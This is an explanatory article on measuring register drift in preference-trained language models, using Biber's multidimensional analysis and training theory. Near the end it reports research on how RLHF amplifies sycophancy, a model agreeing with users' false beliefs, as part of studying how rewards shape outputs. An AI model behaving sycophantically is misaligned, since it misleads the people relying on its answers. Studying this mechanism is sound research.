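# Measuring register drift in preference-optimized language models with corpus linguistics methods

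## What register is and how preference training works

Register drift is a change during training in how a language model's writing varies from one kind of text to another. People write differently in a chat with friends, a news report and a research article, and corpus linguists, who count linguistic features across large collections of text, have measured those differences for decades. A language model trained on all three can reproduce the differences to some degree. Developers then train the model further on judgements of which answers people prefer. This training usually scores every answer on one scale, whatever kind of text it is, so the model may end up writing everything in much the same way.

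### Register, genre and style

Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, define a register as a variety of language "associated with a particular situation of use". An analyst describes a register by setting out the situation (speech or writing, whether the participants interact, what they are trying to do), counting the words and structures common in texts from that situation, and explaining why those features suit it. People in conversation often use *I*, *you* and questions because they address each other directly and talk about their own lives. A news reporter has no particular person to address and normally leaves personal feelings out, so rarely uses these features.

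Biber and Conrad treat genre and style as other ways of looking at the same texts. The genre perspective concerns the conventions that make up a complete text, such as how a letter opens and closes. A genre feature may occur only once, and it often has no function beyond convention. The style perspective, like register analysis, concerns features that recur throughout a text, but it attributes them to the taste of an author or a period.

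Usage outside linguistics is looser. Argamon (2019), in *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis*, complains that much computational work treats "register", "genre" and "text type" as interchangeable and takes its categories from whatever labels a corpus already has. For language models, it helps to distinguish genre from register. Genre can mean the recognised kind of text that a task calls for, such as a news report or a short story, and register can mean the language that goes with a situation, with its typical rates of grammatical features. A model that writes the same way in every genre has a house style, which is close to what Biber and Conrad call style because the situation no longer explains the features.

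Suppose inspectors find cracks in a bridge and the city closes it. A resident tells a friend: "Did you hear they've shut the bridge? I think it's because they found cracks, so I don't know how I'm getting to work." The local paper prints: "The city's Mill Street bridge closed on Tuesday after inspectors found cracks in two support beams. Officials said that repairs would take four months." A year later, an engineering journal publishes this abstract: "Ultrasonic inspection of a 60-year-old steel girder bridge revealed fatigue cracks at welded connections in two primary load-bearing members."

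The resident opens with a question, which draws the friend in, and uses many pronouns. "The bridge" is enough because both of them know which one it is. The clauses are short, so a listener can follow them at the speed of speech. The newspaper writes for strangers, so it gives the name of the bridge, the day and the source, and the possessive in "the city's Mill Street bridge" locates the bridge in few words. The abstract has a single main verb, "revealed", and puts everything else into nouns and their modifiers. A specialist can quickly pick out the method, the object and the result, but most other readers would find it hard to read.

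*Register as a predictor of linguistic variation* (Biber, 2012) gives figures for several of these features. The resident's "I think it's because" omits *that*, while the paper's "said that repairs" includes it. In samples of 1,000 such clauses from each register, *that* was missing from 86% in conversation, 27% in newspapers and 6% in academic prose. Possessives with *'s* occur about 800 times per million words in conversation, 2,300 times in academic writing and 9,000 times in newspapers. The gap is largest for the packed noun phrases of the abstract. In a comparison of 723 conversational texts with 429 research articles, prepositional phrases attached to nouns ("cracks *at welded connections*") were about eight times as common in the articles. The difference between the two registers accounted for 94% of the variation in that feature.

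Few of these features are exclusive to one register. Conversation and news reports both contain nouns and pronouns, but at different rates. One text therefore shows little about a register, and an analyst needs counts from a representative sample. How often a feature occurs is also different from how often it is chosen over an alternative. In conversation, speakers mostly choose the *'s* possessive over *of*, yet *'s* is rarer than in writing because speakers use few possessive constructions of either kind. Multidimensional analysis, Biber's statistical method, uses rates per text to find which features rise and fall together.

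Genre labels can also be too coarse. In *Being Specific about Historical Change*, Biber and Gray (2013) describe how they added articles from *Time* magazine to an older newspaper corpus to track news writing over time. The combined data showed a sharp fall in *that*-clauses between 1875 and 1925, but only because *Time* uses fewer of them than newspapers do. The rate in newspapers had stayed roughly constant. Biber and Gray specialise in register variation, yet they had expected the two sources to count as one register. Comparing a model's "news" with human "news" carries the same risk, since a small mismatch in audience or purpose can look like an effect of training.

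### From base model to assistant

A language model starts out as a base model, which developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model continues text rather than answering questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, gives the example of a quiz question, which a base model is likely to follow with more quiz questions because that is what usually comes next in the training text. Learning to predict text well should also make the model sensitive to register, because the most likely next word depends on whether the text so far is a chat or an abstract.

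The method for turning base models into assistants took its familiar form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from the base model GPT-3. The method begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example answers. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors supplied answers to some 13,000 prompts.

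The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, so a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. These pairs trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training raises the number for preferred answers and lowers it for rejected ones, until the gap between two scores reflects the odds that a contractor would prefer one answer to the other.

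In the last step, the assistant wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the assistant to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the SFT model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It worked well by its own measure, since contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, so the single number hides a good deal of disagreement.

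*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that pursues the same objective as RLHF without a separate reward model. DPO trains directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The paper proves that a model trained this way still contains an implicit reward, a single score for each answer that can be calculated by comparing the model's probabilities with those of the model it started from.

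Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as the final training stage, after SFT and DPO. The model receives a fixed reward if it answers a mathematics problem correctly or follows a checkable instruction, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and no reward otherwise.

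"Preference optimization" covers both RLHF and DPO, and the preferences often no longer come from people. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose data and intermediate versions are public. The preference data for its "Think" models was built without any raters. For each of 200,000 prompts, the preferred answer came from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller relative, Qwen 3 0.6B. The aim was to teach reasoning, but in such data any difference between the two models' writing, including grammar, counts as an improvement. The "Instruct" models train on a mixture of 125,000 pairs of that type, 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 from longer conversations, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage also combines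 automatic checks with scores from a judge model, and its prompts include general chat. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that AI judges may pass on their own biases, and adds that in production developers repeat this process many times, revising data and reward models as they go.

### Where genre could enter

Genre could play a role at any of these steps, but developers seldom record it. For the base model, Ettinger and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 topics and chose each topic's share based on its predicted effect on benchmark scores. A topic such as "Science, Math, and Technology" can include different genres, such as research summaries, forum arguments and news items. The separate sources for academic PDFs and Wikipedia are closer to genre labels.

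Lambert and colleagues sorted more than 900,000 fine-tuning prompts mainly by skill, such as mathematics, coding, knowledge recall, safety and precise instruction following. A request for a eulogy and one for a press release would presumably both be classed as "general".

The InstructGPT contractors labeled prompts by use, which is the closest any of these projects came to recording genre. But the largest category, "generation", made up 45.6% of the prompts and was broad enough to include both short stories and cover letters. The reward model also didn't receive these labels, only the prompt and the answer. When the contractors evaluated finished models, their form had a question about whether an answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant, among others, but none about whether a story read like a story. In Biber and Conrad's terms, this evaluation treated every text as having the same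 situation of use.

A reward model can still respond to genre without a genre label, because its input includes the prompt, which often names the genre. Raters also compare answers to the same prompt, so they never have to choose between genres. A single reward model could in principle learn to reward contractions in dialogue and penalize them in an abstract. Whether real reward models do this has to be tested, and without genre labels their developers have no routine way to test it. Automatic checking of mathematics answers is a simpler case, because the reward is the same whatever the register. Training on that reward does not directly favor any register, though the model's writing may still change as a side effect.

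### The question and three forms of drift

The open questions are whether variation between genres shrinks during this training and, if so, whether the single reward is the reason. Variation could shrink for other reasons. The example answers used in fine-tuning could teach one manner of writing before any reward is used, particularly when they come from very few sources. Most of the fine-tuning answers for Olmo 3 Think came from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Another possibility is that raters want much the same manner in every genre, in which case a separate reward for each genre would change little.

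"Shrinks" also needs care, because register drift can take three forms, alone or together.

In a **shift**, the model's texts move in the same direction in every genre, so the differences between genres remain. Similarly, a person losing their hearing talks louder everywhere, but still talks louder at a football match than in a library.

In **convergence**, the differences between genres shrink. Think of a lawyer whose birthday cards have begun to read like contracts.

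**Narrowing** means that texts within one genre become more alike, though different genres can stay distinct. For example, a family might write all its thank-you letters from one template, but they would still look different from its shopping lists.

In a comparison of noun rates in news reports and short stories, a shift raises both averages together, convergence reduces the gap between them, and narrowing reduces the spread around each average, which may stay the same. Narrowing alone makes genres easier to tell apart, because fewer texts fall where the genres overlap. High accuracy in sorting a model's news from its fiction therefore doesn't rule out convergence, since the averages may have moved closer while the spread fell faster. A loss of output diversity, the subject of *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), doesn't establish convergence either, because a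 model can write near-identical news reports and near-identical stories and still keep the two as far apart as human writers do.

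## How multidimensional analysis measures register

Multidimensional analysis counts dozens of grammatical features in a text and uses the counts to place it on a few scales, such as how conversational or narrative it is. Douglas Biber set out the standard version for English in *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988), and researchers now apply the same features and scales to the output of language models.

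### From counts to dimensions

Biber began with a corpus of 23 registers. According to the University of Bamberg's *Dimensions of English*, a teaching page on the method, the writing came from the LOB Corpus, with about 500 texts in 15 genres, and the speech from the 87 texts of the London-Lund Corpus. Biber added personal and professional letters, which neither corpus covered. The method can only find contrasts that the corpus contains, so a corpus of only research articles could not have revealed the difference between speech and edited prose.

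A program then counted 67 features in every text. They include pronouns, tenses, passives, several kinds of subordinate clause, and word classes such as private verbs (*think*, *believe*), which express a state of mind, and public verbs (*say*, *explain*), which report speech. Most counts become rates per 1,000 words so texts of different lengths are comparable. The exceptions are average word length and the type/token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by its total word count.

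Many of these features are correlated. A text with many contractions, for example, tends to have many present-tense verbs and many uses of *you*. Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains such correlations with a small number of underlying variables, called factors. Each feature has a loading on each factor, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how strongly and in which direction the feature varies with the factor. On Biber's first factor, contractions load at .90 and nouns at −.80, so a text with many contractions usually has relatively few nouns.

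The analyst has to decide how many factors to keep. Analysts usually plot the eigenvalues, which measure how much of the variation each factor accounts for, and look for the point where the curve levels off. *Biber analyzer*, part of the documentation for the free Python package pybiber, demonstrates this on 170 student papers. The first three eigenvalues are about 9.7, 4.5 and 3.0, and the rest decline slowly from 2.5, so the example keeps three factors. This is partly a judgement, and another analyst might keep four or five. Biber's 1988 analysis produced seven factors, but the seventh depends mainly on *seem* and *appear*, and later studies usually work with six.

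The statistics show which features occur together but not why, so the researcher has to interpret each factor. The first factor contrasts *you*, questions and contractions, which suit unplanned talk, with nouns, long words and a varied vocabulary, which suit edited, informative writing. Biber therefore named the first dimension "involved versus informational production". The scores of different registers provide a check on that name. Telephone and face-to-face conversations score around 35, and academic prose around −15. Interviews score a little above 15, which makes sense because the speakers exchange information but have to do it in real time.

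The table lists the six dimensions, with typical features and the registers that score highest or lowest.

| Dimension | Positive pole | Negative pole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved: private verbs, omitted *that*, contractions, present tense, *you*, *I* (conversation) | Informational: nouns, long words, prepositions, varied vocabulary, adjectives before nouns (official documents, academic prose) |
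| 2 | Narrative: past tense, *he* and *she*, perfect verbs such as *had gone*, public verbs (fiction) | Non-narrative: few of these features (broadcasts, texts about hobbies) |
| 3 | Explicit reference: relative clauses with *who* or *which*, phrases such as *in which*, nouns formed from verbs and adjectives (official documents, professional letters) | Situation-dependent reference: adverbs, especially of time and place (sports and other broadcasts) |
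| 4 | Overt persuasion: infinitives, *will*, *must*, *if*-clauses, verbs such as *urge* (professional letters, editorials) | No overt persuasion: few of these features (broadcasts, press reviews) |
| 5 | Abstract: passives, linking words such as *therefore* (academic prose, official documents) | Non-abstract: few of these features (conversation, romance fiction) |
| 6 | Elaboration in real time: *that*-clauses after verbs and adjectives, *this* and *that* (speeches) | Integrated information: few of these features |

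No feature lowers a text's score on Dimensions 2, 4, 5 and 6. A low score on Dimension 4, for example, means only that the text lacks the usual marks of persuasion, and it may still persuade by other means.

All 67 features concern vocabulary and grammar, mostly within a single sentence. As Argamon observes, most multidimensional studies leave out a text's overall structure. If a model ended every story, news report and essay with the same kind of uplifting summary, its dimension scores would barely change.

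### Scoring a text by hand

The University of Bamberg's *Dimension scores* gives the scoring rule. The analyst first standardizes each count by subtracting the reference corpus average and dividing by the standard deviation, so that +1 means one standard deviation above average. Without this step, very common features such as nouns would outweigh rare ones. The analyst then adds the standardized counts of features with positive loadings and subtracts those of features with negative loadings. Each feature counts only toward the dimension on which it loads most strongly.

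Dimension 2 is convenient for an example because it has only six features. Suppose the opening 1,000 words of a detective story have the rates below. The rates, averages and standard deviations are invented, but the loadings are Biber's.

| Feature | Rate in the story | Average | Standard deviation | Standardized count | Loading | Count × loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense verbs | 85 | 40 | 30 | 1.5 | .90 | 1.35 |
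| Third-person pronouns | 50 | 30 | 20 | 1.0 | .73 | 0.73 |
| Perfect verbs | 14 | 8 | 5 | 1.2 | .48 | 0.58 |
| Public verbs | 12 | 8 | 5 | 0.8 | .43 | 0.34 |
| Negation with *no* or *nor* | 1 | 2 | 2 | −0.5 | .40 | −0.20 |
| Present participle clauses | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | .39 | 0.39 |
| Total | | | | 5.0 | | 3.2 |

The story's score is 5.0, the sum of the standardized counts. Biber's fiction registers score between 5 and 7 on this dimension and biographies between 1 and 2, so the story is at the bottom of the range for fiction. On Dimension 1, some standardized counts are also subtracted, so a text with a noun rate one standard deviation above average loses a point.

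The last column shows a different calculation, which multiplies each standardized count by its loading. Biber's procedure uses the loading only to determine whether a feature counts, on which dimension and with which sign. Descriptions of the method often leave this unclear. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) describes the score as a linear combination that uses Biber's published weights, and the weights it lists are the loadings. The pybiber documentation describes loading Biber's factors and "projecting" new texts onto them. Both descriptions are compatible with a simple sum if the "weights" are only plus and minus one, but a reader could easily think they mean multiplying by the loadings.

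Weighting would change the detective story's total to 3.2, which falls between biographies and fiction. It can also reverse the order of two texts. Suppose one text is 2 standard deviations above average in past tense verbs, another is 1.25 above average in both perfect verbs and public verbs, and both are average in everything else. The first text scores lower than the second by the simple sum (2.0 against 2.5) but higher by the weighted one (1.8 against 1.1). A study that uses one scoring rule throughout can still compare its own human and model texts, but its scores are not comparable with those from a study that used the other rule, and weighted scores should not be placed on Biber's 1988 scale.

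Sources also use different cut-offs for the loadings that matter. The University of Bamberg's *Factor loading* uses .30 for interpreting a factor, and pybiber's documentation uses .35. The difference does not matter for Biber's own dimensions, because every feature on the published list reaches .35 on its main factor. In a new factor analysis, the cut-off could change which features count.

### Two ways to prompt a model

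To score a model, a researcher first needs texts from it, and the way of asking for them affects what the scores mean.

In matched continuation, the model receives the first part of a human text and continues it. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave each model the first 500 words of a text from BE21, a corpus of contemporary British English, and compared the model's continuation with what the human author had written next. Base models simply continued the text. Tuned models tended to treat the extract as a task, for example by summarizing it or answering questions in it, so the researchers also instructed them to continue in the same manner and style.

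Matched continuation gives every model text a human counterpart with the same author, topic and audience. This avoids the kind of mismatch Biber and Gray found between *Time* and newspapers. It also works for base models, so it is the natural design for comparing a model before and after training. That comparison has a small flaw, because the tuned model is given an extra instruction that the base model is not.

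Nieth and colleagues have a more basic objection. A prompt with 500 words of a chatty letter already contains contractions and pronouns in about the right proportions, so the model only has to continue the pattern. They argue that such a test mainly measures what the model learned in pretraining, rather than whether it can choose language that suits a situation.

Nieth and colleagues' own prompts described the situation and left the language to the model. For a conversation, the prompt gave details such as the speakers' ages and occupations, their relationship, where they were and what they talked about. For the introduction to a research paper it gave the title and abstract, for a news report a one-sentence summary, and for a short story a writing prompt from an online forum. This is much closer to ordinary use, where people ask for a text without supplying part of it. But base models tend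 not to follow instructions, so the researchers tested only tuned models. Their design therefore can't be used to compare a base model with its tuned version, though it could be used to compare two later stages of training, such as a model after SFT and the same model after DPO.

A tuned model might stay in the right register when continuing a 500-word sample but drift when the prompt only describes the situation. It may then still be able to write in the register but no longer use it by default, and a user could fix this by supplying an example. If the model drifts even after reading the sample, the drift is hard to override and calls for a different remedy.

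The designs overlap somewhat. An abstract is academic prose, so a prompt that includes one gives the model a sample of the register, whereas a list of speakers and topics contains no conversation. If a model does better at research papers than at conversation, this may be part of the reason. Nieth and colleagues also ran versions with up to three complete human examples from other contexts, which gives every genre a sample but makes their design more like matched continuation.

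Prompt wording also has some effect. Nieth and colleagues wrote four alternative versions of their conversation prompt, varying the order, tone and phrasing. The models' distances from human conversation changed, but their ranking stayed the same. Rankings are therefore safer to report than a single absolute distance, at least for conversation, the only register for which they tested alternative prompts.

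### Measuring shift, convergence and narrowing

With scores for human and model texts in several genres, each form of register drift has its own measure.

To measure shift, the researcher subtracts the human mean on a dimension from the model mean in each genre and averages the differences. A shift produces a similar difference in every genre.

To measure convergence, the researcher compares how far apart the genre means are in the model's text and in human text. One simple way is to divide the standard deviation of the model's genre means by that of the human genre means. A ratio of 1 means the model's genres are as spread out as the human genres, and a ratio below 1 means they are closer together.

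To measure narrowing, the researcher divides the variance of the model's scores in one genre by the variance of human scores in that genre. Again, a ratio below 1 means the model's scores vary less.

The following invented means on Dimension 1 show how shift and convergence differ.

| | Personal letters | Stories | Research articles | Mean difference from humans | Ratio of spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
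| Human texts | 20 | 0 | −14 | | |
| Shift only | 12 | −8 | −22 | −8 | 1 |
| Convergence only | 11 | 1 | −6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shift and convergence | 3 | −7 | −14 | −8 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the research articles have not moved. A researcher who tested only research articles would conclude that the model writes like people, and one who tested only letters would find a large difference but could not tell whether it was shift or convergence. In the convergence row, the mean difference is zero because letters have become less involved and research articles more involved, so an average over all genres would hide both changes. A study of register drift therefore needs to test several genres and report them separately.

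The ratio of spreads also fails to detect some changes. If a model swapped the scores of letters and research articles, the ratio would still be 1, so any report has to include the genre means.

These measures compare a model with people, whereas register drift is a change over training. If a tuned model and its base model both have a ratio of 0.7, the tuned model has not converged during training. The researcher needs the same measurements from the base model, or from an earlier stage of the same model, before attributing any difference to preference optimization.

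Multidimensional studies often report R², the share of the variation in scores that group membership explains. CMU TextStat's *Introduction to the mda.biber R package* shows how to calculate it for each dimension. In pybiber's demonstration with student papers, academic discipline explains 55% of the variation on one factor and between 26% and 29% on the other two. Like accuracy in sorting texts by genre, R² can rise solely because the texts within each genre become more alike, so a higher R² does not show that a model's genres have moved further apart. Suppose that the variance between genres and the variance within them are both 16, so that R² is 50%. If training cuts the variance between genres to 8 and the variance within them to 4, R² rises to 67%, although the genres have moved closer together.

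Raw differences are also hard to compare across dimensions. Dimension 1 adds and subtracts 28 features, and Biber's registers span more than 50 points on it, while Dimension 2 has six features and a span of about 10 points. A 3-point difference is therefore minor on Dimension 1 but large on Dimension 2. Milička and colleagues scale each difference by how much the two parts of a human text differ on the same dimension. On average, the later part of a human text scored 1.5 points lower on Dimension 1 than its opening, so a continuation that matched the opening exactly would score slightly too high.

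To measure narrowing, Nieth and colleagues add up the variances of all 67 standardized features. The human total is about 67, because standardizing gives each feature a variance of 1. A model total of 50 would mean that the model's texts vary less overall than human writing, though some features could still vary more.

Narrowing is also the easiest of the three to create by accident. If a researcher uses one generic prompt for a whole register, as Nieth and colleagues say Berber Sardinha did in an earlier comparison, the shared prompt alone will probably make the model's texts more alike than the human texts, which come from many different situations. A low sampling temperature can also cause narrowing. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks its most probable next token, so the same prompt should give the same text each time. Nieth and colleagues gave each text its own prompt and sampled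 at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged.

### Comparing whole collections with MMD

Means and variances describe one dimension or feature at a time, so they can miss differences in how features combine. Suppose human stories have a lot of both dialogue and contractions or little of both, while a model's stories often have one without the other. The average and variance of each feature could still match. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Nieth and colleagues use, can detect such a difference because it compares whole collections of texts.

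It treats each text as a list of 67 standardized counts and gives every pair of texts a similarity. The similarity is 1 when the lists are identical and falls toward 0 as they grow apart. The squared MMD is then:

average similarity between human texts + average similarity between model texts − 2 × average similarity between a human text and a model text

If the two collections follow the same distribution, a human text is on average as similar to a model text as to another human text, and the terms cancel apart from chance differences. The distance grows when texts resemble others in their own collection more than those in the other collection.

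In a small example with one feature and two texts on each side, the human texts have standardized counts of −1 and 1, and both model texts have a count of 0. The averages are equal, so comparing means shows no difference. A standard similarity formula gives two texts one unit apart a similarity of 0.61 and two texts two units apart a similarity of 0.14. The average similarity is then 0.57 among the human texts (counting each text's similarity to itself), 1 among the model texts and 0.61 between the two sides. The squared MMD is 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61, or about 0.35, which reflects the narrower spread of the model texts.

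Either narrowing or a shift could produce a distance of 0.35, and the number does not indicate the direction of a change. Nieth and colleagues therefore return to Biber's dimensions and to individual features to find out what accounts for a distance.

Their version of MMD is also unsuited to measuring convergence between registers. They standardize each register by its own human average, which removes the differences between registers, and they set the rate at which similarity falls with distance separately for each register. This works for finding which model writes the most human-like news. But if a model's news and fiction both move away from their human references, the two distances do not show whether news and fiction have moved closer to each other. Measuring that requires standardizing all registers against one common reference.

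A distance between model and human texts means little without a baseline, because even two sets of human news reports differ when they cover different events and come from different reporters. To measure that baseline, Nieth and colleagues repeatedly drew two non-overlapping samples from the same human corpus and calculated the distance between them. The typical distance fell steeply as the samples grew from 50 to 400 texts and more slowly after that, and they settled on samples of 600. At that size, the range covering 95% of human-to-human distances had an upper end of about 0.0025 in all five registers. A model with a larger distance differs from the human corpus by more than chance would explain.

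This baseline is strict because both human samples come from the same source. All the news reports, for example, came from the BBC. Reports from another British outlet would probably exceed the baseline too, since outlets have different readers and editing rules. Model texts that exceed it therefore differ from the BBC's, but not necessarily from human news in general. Adding a second human source in each genre would make it easier to judge which distances are large.

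### Where measurements go wrong

Feature rates are noisier in shorter texts. A feature that occurs twice per 1,000 words occurs on average 0.8 times in a 400-word text, where one extra occurrence raises the rate by 2.5 per 1,000 words. This noise makes shorter texts look more varied. If the model's texts are longer than the human ones, they can therefore look less varied only because their rates are less noisy. Nieth and colleagues put the minimum for stable counts at about 400 tokens, and cut all their human and model texts at 400, or at the end of the next sentence if it came before 440.

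The type/token ratio falls as a text gets longer, because writers repeat more words. pybiber instead uses a moving average of the ratio over stretches of text. Cutting every text off at the same point also helps, and it ensures that the analyst compares openings with openings.

Before software can count most features, a program called a tagger has to label each word's part of speech, and taggers make mistakes. These mistakes distort a comparison mainly when they affect human and model texts unequally. That is a risk with conversation, because a tagger is likely to handle the false starts and fragments of real speech worse than a model's tidy dialogue. The spoken corpus that Nieth and colleagues used already had part-of-speech labels, but they relabeled it with the tagger they used for their other texts, because a different one would have introduced a bias. The corpus's compilers had also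 removed names and other personal details, so Nieth and colleagues filled the gaps with invented ones.

Tuned models often add conversational phrases to the requested text, such as "Certainly! Here's your article" or an offer to make changes. The contractions and second-person pronouns in these phrases raise the score on Dimension 1, and even one such sentence can affect the score of a 400-word text. Nieth and colleagues told the models to output only the text and began each answer for them with "Certainly, here is my answer:" so that the models would not add their own introductions. Markdown, the set of symbols that chat models use for headings and bullet points, can also affect the measurements because a bulleted list has few finite verbs and no clear sentence boundaries. Deleting this formatting would hide a feature of the model's writing, but leaving it in may cause tagging errors. One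 solution is to measure formatting separately and remove the symbols from human and model texts by the same rule.

Biber's dimensions come from a corpus that predates the web. Argamon reports that later work on diverse corpora has found similar factors, but forum posts and chatbot answers could still vary in ways that the texts in the 1988 corpus did not. The analysis tool from Lancaster University can either apply Biber's dimensions or run a new factor analysis. A common rule of thumb is that a new analysis needs at least five texts per feature, or 335 texts for 67 features. A new analysis also produces new scales, so the scores can't be compared directly with those of Biber's registers. If the new corpus mixes human and model texts, one of the factors may simply separate the two. Languages other than English require their own analysis. Milička and colleagues, for example, analyzed Czech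 with a separate model that has 137 features and eight dimensions.

The tools differ as well. Biber's program, the Biber Tagger, is not publicly available, but *Variation across Speech and Writing* describes its rules in detail. According to *The Multi-Feature Tagger of English (MFTE)*, a paper about a newer tagger, Andrea Nini rebuilt the 1988 version from those rules. Nini's program, the Multidimensional Analysis Tagger (MAT), uses the Stanford Tagger for parts of speech and places texts directly on the 1988 dimensions. Milička and colleagues used MAT, while Nieth and colleagues used pybiber, which relies on the language-processing library spaCy instead. Pybiber has a counterpart for the programming language R called pseudobibeR.

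Even simple features can have different definitions. Le Foll's *Linguistic Features* explains that the Biber Tagger and MAT first identify predicative adjectives ("the tea is hot") and then count attributive ones ("hot tea") from those that remain. A predicative adjective that the program misses can therefore be counted as attributive, which affects the Dimension 1 score. According to Lancaster University's guide, results are fully comparable with Biber's dimensions only if they come from the Biber Tagger itself. This problem is manageable in a study of register drift if one tool processes all the texts, because the conclusions depend on differences between human and model texts or between training stages. Combining scores from several papers is riskier.

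Signs and labels also need checking, because misreading either could lead someone to report a change in the wrong direction. On Biber's Dimension 3, relative clauses count positively and adverbs of time and place negatively, so a high score indicates explicit reference. Milička and colleagues reverse these poles in their list of dimensions. They also define a difference as the human score minus the model's, so a positive number means the model scored lower. The quickest check is to look at the features themselves, in this case whether the model's texts contain more or fewer relative clauses.

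Other methods do not use grammatical features. A style embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, after training that places texts in a similar style close together. MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures the distance between two collections of texts by grouping a language model's embeddings into clusters and comparing how each collection is distributed over them. These methods can detect differences that a list of 67 features omits, and Nieth and colleagues note that MAUVE's results correlate closely with human judgements. But the numbers in an embedding have no individual meaning. If MAUVE showed that a model's news reports had moved away from human ones, an analyst could not tell from the result whether the model used more nouns or fewer past-tense verbs, or had merely begun to write about different events. With Biber's features,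 an analyst can trace a change in score to particular words and clauses.

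## What theory predicts when one reward scores every genre

Because a reward model also reads the prompt, training on a single reward number for every genre will reduce register differences only if something else goes wrong as well. Under idealized conditions, an exact formula describes the model that training should produce, and one can use it to calculate how a given kind of reward would change dimension scores.

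### The optimum that training aims for

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If r is the reward, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Adding five points to both rewards does not change the probability.

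The penalty that keeps the new model close to a reference model, usually the SFT model, normally uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This measure takes the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become and averages this over the new model's answers. Training maximizes

average reward − β × KL divergence

where β sets the price of moving away. Most RLHF implementations use this penalty, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook. For each prompt, the best possible model satisfies

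new probability of an answer ∝ reference probability × e^(reward/β)

DPO has the same optimum, so the formula covers both methods. Suppose two answers are equally probable under the reference model and one earns 0.5 more reward. The higher-reward answer becomes 1.6 times as probable as the other at β = 1, and 148 times as probable at β = 0.1. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for β, so small differences in reward can produce large differences in probability.

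The formula assumes that the model can represent any distribution over answers and that training finds the global optimum, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) state in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. Real training stops early and uses a network with limited capacity, so it probably falls short of this optimum.

The formula also applies to each prompt separately, so it does not connect letters with abstracts. In a real model, the same weights produce both, so a change learned from one genre may spread to the other. Genres could therefore converge in a way the theory does not predict, even under a perfectly genre-aware reward.

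### How a reward can end up ignoring genre

The simplest further cause is a style preference that applies equally in every genre. Raters might have such a preference, but a reward model can also acquire one from raters who don't. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that nearly every pair of answers in a preference dataset is unique, so a reward model can learn to rank the pairs correctly from the answers alone. The training loss falls as it should even if the model ignores the prompt.

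Mao and colleagues tested this on a strong public reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, by replacing the prompts in two of its training datasets with random other prompts. The reward gaps between preferred and rejected answers stayed centered around their original values, although they should have mostly vanished because neither answer now fitted the prompt. Much of the reward therefore didn't depend on the prompt, which they call "prompt-free" reward.

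A reward model that scores responses without seeing the prompt may still distinguish genres, because a text's genre is usually recognizable from the text itself. It could learn to penalize contractions in text that resembles academic prose. But it couldn't detect a mismatch between the response and the request. If someone asks for an abstract and the language model writes something closer to a blog post, the reward model would score it as a blog post and might give it a high score.

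According to the abstract of *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models*, training on rankings eventually produces the same distribution of rewards for every prompt. A request for a short story has many good answers, so its rewards should form a continuous range, while the rewards for a specific question should divide more sharply. If both have the same distribution, training may select among stories as harshly as among factual answers. The distributions become identical in the final phase of reward-model training, so stopping earlier may prevent this.

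Drift does not even require a preference about style. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that, at the optimum, the average of any feature rises exactly when the feature has a positive covariance with e^(reward/β) among the reference model's answers. When training pressure is weak, the change is approximately

covariance of the feature with the reward / β

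Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse quantity, so in their paper a larger β means more pressure. If raters prefer more informative answers, and those answers happen to contain more nouns and fewer pronouns, training would lower Dimension 1 scores even if no rater had an opinion about pronouns.

Shapira and colleagues checked the mechanism on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt, and the agreeing answers earned a higher reward on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreeing answers had earned more and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. The same test would work for a grammatical feature such as noun frequency,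 by comparing answers with many nouns to answers with few.

### A worked example with two genres

This example is invented, though its means are close to Biber's for the same registers. Suppose a reference model's Dimension 1 scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 35 in conversation and −15 in academic prose, and a standard deviation of 10 in both. The reward depends only on the score, s.

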